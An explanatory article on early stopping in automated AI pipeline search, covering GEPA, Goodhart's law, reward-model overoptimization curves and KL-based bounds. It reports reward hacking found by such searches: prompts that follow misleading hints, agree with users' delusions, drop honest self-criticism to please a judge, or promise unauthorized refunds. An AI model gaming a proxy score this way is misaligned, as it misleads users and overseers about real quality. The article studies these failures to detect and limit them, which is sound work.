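# Early stopping of automated pipeline search before scores part from real quality

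## Pipeline search and the score it optimizes

An AI pipeline is a system that does one job by combining calls to a language model, the prompts that instruct it, tools such as a search engine or a database, and the code that passes results between them. Engineers can tune these parts by hand or use pipeline search, an automated outer loop that proposes changed pipelines, scores them and keeps the better ones. The search maximizes a score that usually only approximates what the designers want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early stopping means ending the search before the score diverges from the quality it is meant to measure.

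Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-support pipeline. One model call sorts each message by topic, a retrieval step fetches the relevant store policy, and a second model call drafts the reply. Nobody has time to read thousands of drafts, so a judge model (a language model with a grading rubric) scores each reply from 0 to 1. The retailer wants customers' problems solved correctly and within policy, but the judge model receives only the text of the exchange and cannot look up the order.

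### How GEPA tunes a pipeline

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a program that improves the prompts in such a system. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define its object, a "compound AI system", as any modular system of one or more language-model calls, possibly mixed with tool calls, under arbitrary control flow. If Φ is the pipeline and Π the set of all its prompts, the problem is to find the Π that maximizes

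E[ μ(Φ(x; Π), m) ], using at most B rollouts.

Here x is a task, m is the material used to grade it (such as a reference answer, a rubric or unit tests), μ is the metric, and the average is over the whole distribution of tasks. A rollout is one run of the pipeline together with its grading. GEPA changes only the prompts, not the models' weights.

Before the loop starts, GEPA splits its training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. It then scores the starting pipeline on every validation task and adds that pipeline to a pool of candidates.

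1. Pick a candidate from the pool.
2. Choose one of its modules, in rotation, and run the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks, recording the intermediate steps and the marks.
3. Give a language model the module's current prompt, these records and any written comments from the grader, and have it rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the rewritten version on the same small batch, and drop it unless the average mark went up.
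5. Add a version that passes to the pool, and score it on the full validation set.
6. Repeat until the budget B runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

In the retailer's case, the batch might contain three complaints about late parcels whose replies got low marks because they gave no delivery date. The rewriting model adds an instruction to state the date, the marks for those three replies rise, and the new version goes on to validation.

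Always refining the top-scoring candidate tends to get the search stuck, so GEPA chooses differently in step 1. It records the best score any candidate has reached on each validation task, keeps the candidates that lead on at least one task, and removes those that another candidate dominates. It then picks randomly from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks each one leads. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.44 points with this method, against 6.05 for always picking the top scorer. The search therefore branches, so one can't simply go back a few steps along a single line of ever-better pipelines.

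Across six benchmarks with the same model, the searches used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, mostly for validation scoring. The loop repeatedly uses the same validation tasks, which affects how far their scores can be trusted.

Newer systems search over more than prompts. The online guide *Harness Optimization* describes Meta-Harness, a 2026 system in which a coding agent rewrites the program around the model, including its retrieval logic, memory and tool definitions. A typical run evaluates about 60 candidates over 20 iterations and saves each one's source code, scores and execution records. The loop works like GEPA's but searches a much larger space of possible changes.

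### Validation score, held-out score and true quality

It is easy to speak of "the score" as if there were one. For any candidate there are three quantities to keep apart. The validation score V is the average mark on the validation tasks, and it alone decides what GEPA returns. The held-out score H is the average mark under the same metric on a held-out set, meaning tasks that the search never uses to propose or select candidates. True quality Q is what the designers want from the pipeline, which for the retailer is the share of problems that the replies solve correctly. With all three on one scale,

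V − Q = (V − H) + (H − Q).

The first bracket comes from sampling noise, and selecting the top scorer makes it larger. Suppose the validation set holds 100 messages, the judge model marks each reply pass or fail, and twenty candidates all have the same long-run pass rate of 70%. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score 78 or 79% on average, but it would average only 70% on fresh messages. In practice the candidates answer the same messages, so their errors overlap and the best score is inflated by less.

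Real searches can make a pipeline worse in this way. The starting pipeline is always in GEPA's pool, so whatever GEPA returns has scored at least as well as the start on the validation tasks. Yet one variant, which also merges modules from different candidates, scored 28.23 on the test set of the instruction-following benchmark IFBench with Qwen3 8B, where the original pipeline had scored 36.90. Part of that drop may come from test tasks that differ in kind from the validation tasks, a problem that more validation data of the same sort would not fix. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimization methods on four tasks, three times each, with the model Claude Haiku. Of the 72 runs, 49% ended below the model's score without any optimization. On one of the four tasks, though, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. Agrawal and colleagues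 found average gains of 9.62 and 12.19 points for GEPA on the two models they tried, so the coin-flip result can't hold in general. Whether a search can find a real improvement probably depends a good deal on the task.

The second bracket, H − Q, exists because the metric is wrong. Suppose the rewriting model adds an instruction to promise every unhappy customer a full refund within two days. The judge model cannot check whether store policy allows this, and the replies read as helpful and decisive, so their marks go up on both the validation and held-out messages. Scoring another ten thousand messages would only measure the inflated mark more precisely. This is an exploit, a behavior that scores highly on the proxy but lacks true quality.

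Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the rate at which a judge model approved the system's stated rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, so anyone judging it by the approval rate would have wrongly thought it more than three times as good. Overoptimization in the strict sense requires true quality to fall as the proxy score rises, which did not happen here.

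Wahi defines the proxy gap as the proxy score minus true quality, each averaged over the whole distribution of tasks so that sampling noise does not affect it. The subtraction makes sense only when both are on a common scale, and Wahi recommends also reporting the two numbers separately. Nobody observes true quality directly, so experiments substitute a stronger "gold" scorer, expert labels, or independently written tests. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found that GEPA generally lowered the intended reward. They could compute that reward alongside the flawed one because they had chosen tasks with known flaws, whereas a retailer with an ordinary judge model has no second score to compare.

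A larger or fresh validation set reduces the noise, but correcting a wrong metric requires information from outside that metric. The usual engineering advice addresses only the noise. *Harness Optimization* recommends testing on held-out tasks and stopping early if the validation gap widens. That catches a pipeline that has overfitted to a hundred particular messages, but it would miss the refund promises because V and H rise together.

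### Why the outer loop matters when every part is a bounded service

A natural objection is that this matters little, because a support pipeline is only a sorter, a retriever and a drafter, each doing a narrow job. Drexler (2019) gives the fullest statement of that view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposes that advanced AI will consist of many services instead of one general agent. The forum LessWrong defines a service in this sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In Drexler's standard example, a translation system may need deep knowledge of the world and still only turn one text into another.

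Drexler argues that improving a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that strong optimization narrows a system because it removes abilities that use resources without serving the task. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Drexler also argues that a system whose parts each behave rationally does not have to maximize anything as a whole.

Pipeline search scores the outcome of each complete pipeline, not its individual components, and keeps the pipeline that scores best. The drafter that promises refunds is kept because the pipeline containing it scored higher. This can happen even if no component contains any representation of the judge model.

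Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed experimentally that adding an outer loop can change what a system does while the metric stays fixed. In one test, a learner chooses each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that trains on immediate reward alone ought to defect, and with ordinary training nearly all of them did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. The reward function had not changed, but selection had favored learners that happened to benefit from the delayed reward.

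They also built a toy news recommender whose metric was accuracy in predicting clicks. Such a system can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders above 60% accuracy, so a recommender had to be fairly competent to learn to change its audience. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric specifies the goal, but the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the system reaches it.

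This carries over only partly to GEPA. Their learners acted in a world that their own earlier actions had changed, whereas GEPA scores candidates on a fixed list of tasks. With a fixed list of messages, the retailer's candidates can't influence the customers. If the retailer scored candidates by live customer ratings, the parallel would be close. The effect also doesn't require an outer loop, since a plain learning method called Q-learning failed the cooperation test in three of five runs without one. Selection by outcome does carry over to GEPA, and it favors any route to a high score that the proposals happen to include.

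Whether to call the result goal-directed is partly a matter of definition. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as an agent when doing so predicts its behavior. Their example is the actor-critic method in machine learning, in which a critic is trained to predict rewards accurately and an actor is trained to get high predictions from the critic. Neither maximizes the reward, but the pair behaves as if it did, and they show formally when describing the two-part system as one agent is a faithful simplification. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a similar example, in which no single termite plausibly has the goal of building a mound, but that goal predicts what the colony does. By the same standard, describing a pipeline as pursuing high marks from the judge model helps predict which candidates a long search will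 return, without implying anything about what happens inside any of its parts.

Drexler's position is closer to this than it first appears. In his report, he warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behavior, and that optimizing an adviser for results favors advice that manipulates the client. His argument that strong optimization is safe also requires the objective to penalize unintended effects that matter to people, which a rubric with no penalty for false promises fails to do.

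### Stopping rules and the peak

If selection pressure is what harms true quality, the obvious remedy is to apply less of it. Optimization pressure measures how strongly a search has optimized its proxy score, and for GEPA the simplest measure is the number of candidates tried, t. If stopped after t candidates, the search would return the candidate c(t). The peak is the value of t at which the true quality of c(t) is highest. A search may never reach a peak within its budget, or true quality may peak and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

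A stopping rule specifies when the search ends and which stored candidate it returns. GEPA, as published, stops when the budget runs out and returns the candidate with the highest validation score, so its rule doesn't take true quality into account at either step.

The second decision matters because these searches keep their old candidates. Take some invented figures for the retailer:

| Candidates tried | Judge model's average mark for c(t) | Problems solved correctly |
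|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

Of these three points, true quality is highest at 30. A search that continues to 60 wastes some rollouts, but the better pipeline is still in the pool, and the retailer could deploy it. In practice, however, the retailer doesn't have the true quality in the right-hand column and would have to choose by the score in the middle column, which is highest in the last row.

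Going back to an earlier candidate can work well when the final choice relies on something better than the score the search optimized. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* describes a self-tuning system for finding symptoms such as brain fog in clinical text. Its optimization loop was prone to catastrophic failure, but letting the loop run and having a separate selector agent choose the best outcome prevented those failures entirely. With a trustworthy selector, running too long costs only money. When the final choice also relies on the proxy score, the stopping time matters much more, because every further candidate is another chance for an exploit to score highest.

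The difficulty is more in knowing when to stop than in stopping, since anyone can halt a loop and reload an earlier file. Can the search stop near the peak of true quality when nobody observes that quality along the way, and what would its operators need to know about the noise in the score or the error in the metric to do so?

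## How true quality rises and falls as a proxy is optimized

Finding the peak in true quality requires measuring it during optimization, but human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large model in place of human judges, and many later experiments copy their design. Gao et al. optimized single language models, not pipelines. The shape of their curves may well apply to pipeline search, but their unit of optimization pressure applies poorly.

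### The gold-model experiment

A reward model is a language model adapted to estimate, as a single number, how much people would like a response. Developers normally train one on comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses. Gao and colleagues instead took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the responses' true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

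They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters (the "policy") against one proxy at a time, using two methods. Best-of-n draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Neither method used the gold scores, which they computed separately. They shifted all scores so that the unoptimized policy averaged zero.

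With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. This holds for averages over many prompts, but single prompts can look different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "a sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was "a tornado", which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was "a pothole", whose gold score of 0.55 was the highest of all. A pipeline search averages its score over many tasks but usually runs only once, so the true quality of its successive winners may vary just as unevenly.

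### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by KL divergence. If π₀ is the original policy and π the optimized one, then

KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over responses y drawn from π.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as π favors responses that π₀ rarely gave. Writing d for the square root of KL and R for the average gold score, they found that these two formulas fit:

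- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α is how fast optimization improves true quality at first, and β is how fast that benefit shrinks as optimization continues. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

For best-of-n the slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

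d* = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd*.

(The caption to the original chart of maximum best-of-n scores gives α/(2β), which is the location of the peak and not its height.)

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n peak is at d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. The table also includes a worse proxy, with β = 0.5.

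| Samples n | KL in nats | R if β = 0.2 | R if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 0.09 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | −0.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −1.84 |

With the better proxy, the curve is very flat near its peak. Any number of samples between about 120 and 31,000 gives a gold score within 5% of the maximum, and the gains would not disappear completely until about 200 billion samples, so an operator hardly needs a stopping rule. With the worse proxy, the peak comes at about six samples, and by 150 the policy is no better than at the start. The value of stopping on time therefore depends mostly on β, which nobody can determine from the proxy score.

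The reinforcement learning peak is more sensitive to α and β because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.36, moves it to 35 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is encouraging for predicting a decline before it happens, but the fit used gold scores from the early part of the curve, which an operator with only a judge model doesn't have.

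### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α fixed and let only β fall. Lambert summarizes the curves in *Lecture 9* as showing that, with larger proxies, true quality peaks later and falls more gently.

Training the proxy on more data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed a law that combines data and divergence.

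Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This comparison covers only two sizes.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. They describe the effect on the gold score as akin to early stopping. If this holds generally, a penalty can't reach a higher peak gold score than a well-timed stop could. However, they warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*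 (2025) states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps.

### Later replications and exceptions

Performance can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, performance rose and then fell as KL increased. Under loose constraints, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and was lower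 by the end of that pass.

The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, trained with a method called IPO, showed little or no decline. In direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model, and this result need not conflict with the earlier finding on policy size.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but not one particular equation for it, and the choice of equation matters when an operator uses early scores to predict a peak that the search hasn't reached.

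Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the gold-model design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round of training, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and went below zero, meaning the policy's responses had become worse than average on their scale.

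True quality can also fall a lot while the trained score changes very little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a model for medical consultation by reinforcement learning against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks. Coverage of the rubric's criteria rose by five points, but appropriateness, measured on criteria that training never used, fell by twenty-eight, to less than half of the untrained model's level. When judge models from two other families compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. These results compare the model only before and after training, so they can't show whether quality rose at any point during training.

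Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report the most mixed evidence in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained story-writing policies with language models as judges, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501 by step 460. With a judge of the same size that gave only the verdict, the policy reached 961. Several policies trained with verdict-only judges were still at or near their best when the recorded runs ended, so they may peak later or may not peak within any practical budget.

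With the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smallest near the end. Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured KL rather than steps, and the larger policies here may have moved further per step. Raychev and colleagues also found that loosening the KL constraint raised the best gold rating from 357 at the tightest setting to 1,122 at the loosest. Over that range, an operator who kept the policy close to its start as a precaution would have given up most of the gain.

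These findings depend on the gold scorer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks a training judge and a stronger gold judge every 20 steps, points out that a constant bias in either judge only shifts its curve up or down and can't make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that grows as the outputs change is more serious, and Raychev and colleagues found a possible case. In one of their runs, 94% of the stories written at the measured peak opened with the same line, so human readers might well have placed the peak earlier.

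### The KL cost of best-of-n

To use any of these curves for pipeline search, an operator needs to measure how far the search has gone. Best-of-n has the simplest measure, because its KL divergence can be calculated from n alone.

Rank the possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of the original policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a u below some value x only if all n draws do, which happens with probability xⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and KL is the average of the logarithm of that density:

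KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n under this density. A hundred candidates cost 3.6 nats and a thousand cost 5.9, so ten times the candidates adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The most that best-of-n can do is return the better output every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is so unlikely that the n draws almost never include a repeat. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended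 the bound to a wider class of models and gave conditions for equality. The gap could be large for pipelines, because a language model asked a hundred times to rewrite the same prompt may return only a handful of versions that really differ.

KL also limits how much any score can change. Suppose a score has standard deviation σ under the original distribution, with tails no heavier than a bell curve's. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof that, for any positive number s,

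average gain ≤ KL/s + sσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives a ceiling of σ√(2·KL) on the gain from optimization. Mroueh derives the same ceiling. It is proportional to d, which is why d is the natural variable in the formulas above. The same argument applies to losses, so if true quality meets the same tail condition, its average can't fall by more than σ√(2·KL).

### Pipelines proposed independently

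In the simplest pipeline search, the retailer from the previous section has a language model write 100 versions of the support pipeline independently and keeps the one the judge model scores highest. This is best-of-n applied to whole pipelines instead of responses. The KL divergence between the selected and proposed pipelines is at most 3.6 nats, which limits the change in average true quality to 2.7 standard deviations. If true quality has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among the proposed pipelines, selection can lower it by at most about 13 points on average.

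This is an average over many repetitions of the whole search, and the retailer runs the search once. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposed pipelines promises a refund in every reply, that the others never do, and that the judge model scores the refund pipeline highest. A search of 100 candidates will include such a pipeline, and so return it, 63% of the time. Across many searches, the share of replies that promise a refund rises from 1% to 63%, a shift of 2.3 nats, which is well within the limit of 3.6 for 100 candidates. But if the retailer's search returns the refund pipeline, all its customers are promised refunds. That is a shift of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the average proposal, which is over the limit. If only one proposal in a million promised refunds, returning it would mean a shift of 13.8 nats, and the limit would still be 3.6. The KL is infinite when measured from an original pipeline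 that never promised refunds.

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of returning any particular kind of pipeline by at most n, because the density given in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), the same n·uⁿ⁻¹ as above, is never greater than n. If one proposal in a million is harmful, a search of 100 candidates has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning a harmful one. The retailer can rely on that limit only if it knows how rare harmful proposals are and the 100 candidates are independent.

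### Searches that learn from their scores

In GEPA and Meta-Harness the candidates aren't independent, because the proposer works from earlier candidates and their scores.

Building on winners is enough to make the formula fail, because the same number of candidates can then produce very different amounts of pressure. Suppose two searches each try 100 candidates. One draws all 100 at once and keeps the best. The other runs ten rounds, each time drawing ten variations on the current winner and keeping the best of those. Each round can add up to 1.4 nats, so the limit rises from 3.6 nats for the single draw to 14 for the ten rounds. If each variation changes the proxy score by a random amount with standard deviation 1, the single draw gains about 2.5 on average and the ten rounds gain about 15.

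The limit of 14 nats no longer applies if the proposer can read feedback, because that limit assumes that the proposer makes random variations and that only the selection depends on scores. If the judge model's feedback includes positive comments on replies that offer money back, a capable rewriting model can add a refund promise on its first attempt, so the search can move a very long way after trying one candidate.

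For the part of the proxy gap that comes from sampling noise, a bound exists that does allow for learning. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study an analyst who looks at data and then decides which result to report. If each possible result has noise with standard deviation σ, again without heavy tails, the average bias in the reported one is at most

σ√(2I),

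where I is the mutual information between the choice and the noise, a measure in nats of how much the choice depends on chance features of the data. If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, I is zero and so is the bias. If the analyst reports the largest of m independent and equally good results, I is log m. For the twenty equal candidates of the previous section, with a standard error of 4.6 points, the bound is 11 points, and the true inflation was 8 or 9.

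Russo and Zou illustrate the effect of learning with two analysts who search for genes linked to weight loss. Alice decides beforehand which weight change to study and reports the strongest of 2,000 correlations. Bob looks at some plots, picks one of three weight changes based on them, discards half of the genes and reports the strongest of the remaining 1,000 correlations. Bob computes fewer correlations than Alice, but with different data he could have reported any of 6,000.

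A pipeline search is in Bob's position. Suppose it runs 60 rounds, makes one accept-or-reject decision per round on the validation tasks, and returns the last accepted candidate. The decisions could have gone 2⁶⁰ different ways, so I could be as large as 60 × log 2, or 42 nats. Counting only the 60 candidates would give log 60, or 4.1 nats, so the bound on the bias is about three times as high as that count would suggest. A real search probably uses much less information than this worst case, since most candidates are clearly better or worse than their parents. The bound also covers only noise, so an exploit such as the refund promise adds nothing to I.

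### Restarts and repeated searches

An operator who distrusts the result of a long search may stop it and start again. Whether this reduces the optimization pressure on the proxy depends on what the operator keeps from the first search.

Running five independent searches of 100 random candidates and keeping the overall winner by proxy score is the same as running one search of 500, and it applies up to 5.2 nats of optimization instead of 3.6. Stopping each search early doesn't help if the final winner is still the one with the highest proxy score. Engineers also tend to forget abandoned runs. If they reran the search with a new random seed because the first result looked disappointing, the first run's candidates also count.

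Starting each new search from the last winner works worse than starting over. Wolf and colleagues compared the two approaches over four rounds, training a new proxy each round on fresh gold labels. Policies that continued from the previous round began each round at a higher KL. Once such a policy had overoptimized, it was hard to recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model each round, with a proxy trained on all the labels so far, did best, although the gains became small after three rounds.

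That success depends on the fresh labels. Gao and colleagues had predicted from their formula that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. A retailer who restarts the search with the same judge model gets none of this benefit, because a judge with the same flaws scores the new candidates.

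### Why KL does not compare across methods

The evidence suggests that KL does not measure optimization pressure on the same scale for every method, so an operator can't assume that the peak for one method applies to another. In the original experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, roughly ten times as much by Lambert's estimate, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Best-of-n selects only from the original policy's responses, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the result of the previous one, and without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

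KL also measures every change in a policy's outputs, whether or not it affects quality. If a policy switches to a different but equally good greeting in every reply, KL rises, but the proxy score and true quality need not change. A small change in the right place can alter behavior a great deal while barely raising KL. Even with the same method, a given KL can have different effects in different models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports severe overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter model at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters.

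True quality can also be plotted against the proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on this axis, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher gold score. *RePO* (2025), which presents an alignment method without a reference model, uses the average reward margin, the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses. The reinforcement learning formula fitted its win rates on that axis too. A pipeline operator always has the proxy score, so a rule such as "stop when the average mark reaches 0.80" would be easy to apply. But setting the right threshold requires true scores, and a new judge model or rubric would change it.

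KL divergence is rarely usable for whole pipelines. If a search replaces the retrieval code or adds a tool, the new pipeline will produce replies that the original could never have written, and the divergence is then infinite whether the change is good or bad. The remaining option is to count candidates or rollouts, which works as a scale within one search setup, with the same starting pipeline, rewriting model, feedback and judge. If the retailer found that true quality peaked at 30 candidates and then switched to a stronger rewriting model, it would have to measure again, because 30 rewrites by the new model might take the pipeline much further from its starting point.

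## What happens to real quality during pipeline search

The curves for single language models have true scores at many points along the way. But most studies of pipeline search measured true quality only at the start and the end, or only at the end, so they can show that a search made a pipeline better or worse but not when the change happened.

### Three tasks with a flawed reward

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA searches on three tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward and a true reward, both ranging from 0 to 1.

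In the Hinted MMLU task, a model answers multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test. Half of the questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as an answer field in the question's metadata. On those questions, the model receives the proxy reward for giving the hinted answer, while the true reward is always based on the correct one.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true, and notes on their past conversations show whether they trust AI or are skeptical of it. For trusting users, the proxy reward measures how much the reply agrees with the delusion. The true reward scores the reply on criteria such as whether it offers a more realistic explanation, and penalizes agreement.

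In Word Chain, the model links two words through a chain whose neighboring words appear together in a set phrase, then lists reasons its links might be invalid. The judge model reads the whole response, so admitting a weakness can lower the score. The true reward averages the judge's score for the chain without commentary and a score for whether the response contains any real self-criticism.

An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote its prompt. Each search could use up to 1,000 scored runs. Each accepted prompt took about 70 runs (two batches of 10 tasks and one pass over the 50 validation tasks), so a search could accept at most 13 prompts.

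Biddulph and Carroll compared averages before and after the search. In general the true reward fell, while the proxy reward and the hacking rate rose. The hacking rate is the share of responses that use the exploit when they have the chance. For the prompt with the highest proxy reward on each task, the final figures were:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (six kinds of hint) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94 to 100% |
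| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These are the top prompts by proxy reward from many searches, so they are worse than typical. In Word Chain, the searches averaged a true reward of 0.39 and a hacking rate of 47%.

The cause is the metric, and its effect can be calculated in Hinted MMLU. With one kind of hint, the model followed every hint, which earned it 0.50 of its 0.89 proxy reward. The other 0.39 came from the half of the questions without hints, so it answered 78% of those correctly. If it had ignored the hints and been equally accurate on all questions, its true reward would have been 0.78 instead of 0.39, and its proxy reward would have been at most 0.50. The two rewards conflict directly on half of the questions. True quality can rise early in such a search if an edit makes a harmless fix, such as correcting the answer format, but every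 step toward following the hints lowers it.

Word Chain is less clear-cut. Self-criticism makes up half of the true reward, and with a hacking rate of 92%, only 8% of responses contained real self-criticism. A true reward of 0.24 therefore implies a mark of about 0.40 for the chains alone. The same judge model gave 0.63 when it could also read the confident commentary, so more than a third of the proxy reward came from the commentary. The same calculation for the average search gives a chain mark of about 0.25, so the top prompt may well have produced better chains than most. Its true reward is low mainly because it produced so little real self-criticism, and someone who cared only about the chains might prefer this prompt.

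An operator who wanted to stop early would need to know whether an earlier candidate had a higher true reward than the final one, and the published results don't show this. Biddulph and Carroll measured how often earlier, superseded prompts led to hacking, but they grouped those prompts by hacking rate, not by when the search found them, and didn't report their true rewards. Better prompts did exist close to the final ones. When a language model deleted the instructions that described the exploit, the average true reward in Word Chain rose from 0.39 to 0.49. But the search may never have visited anything like these edited prompts.

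These results may also overstate the danger of an ordinary search, because the before-and-after comparison comes from searches in which the researchers told the rewriting model to look for exploits. Without that instruction, the results in Hinted MMLU were nearly the same, but in each of the other two tasks only one search in nine exceeded a 60% hacking rate. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that alignment training had made the rewriting models reluctant to propose exploits. If so, a retailer's search might be safe for a while because of the model that writes the candidates rather than the score.

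### Gains that came from noise

A search can also raise its score without any exploit. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Full evaluations are expensive, so they wanted a small set of tasks on which each model would score about the same as on the whole benchmark. They measured the error as the difference between a model's scores on the small set and the full benchmark, using models they had not used to choose the tasks.

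An appendix to the paper describes an automated search over methods for choosing the tasks, and reports that its validation gains did not generalize to the held-out model. This suggests that the search fitted noise in the validation models rather than finding an exploit.

Other figures from Aggarwal and colleagues show how noisy such an error can be. For one benchmark they settled on 50 tasks, and the average error across nine held-out models was 2.16 points. With 49 tasks it was 4.36, and with 51 it was 4.21. Adding or removing one task should make almost no difference, so shifts of about two points are probably luck. A search that compares many methods on such data could easily pick one that scored well by luck.

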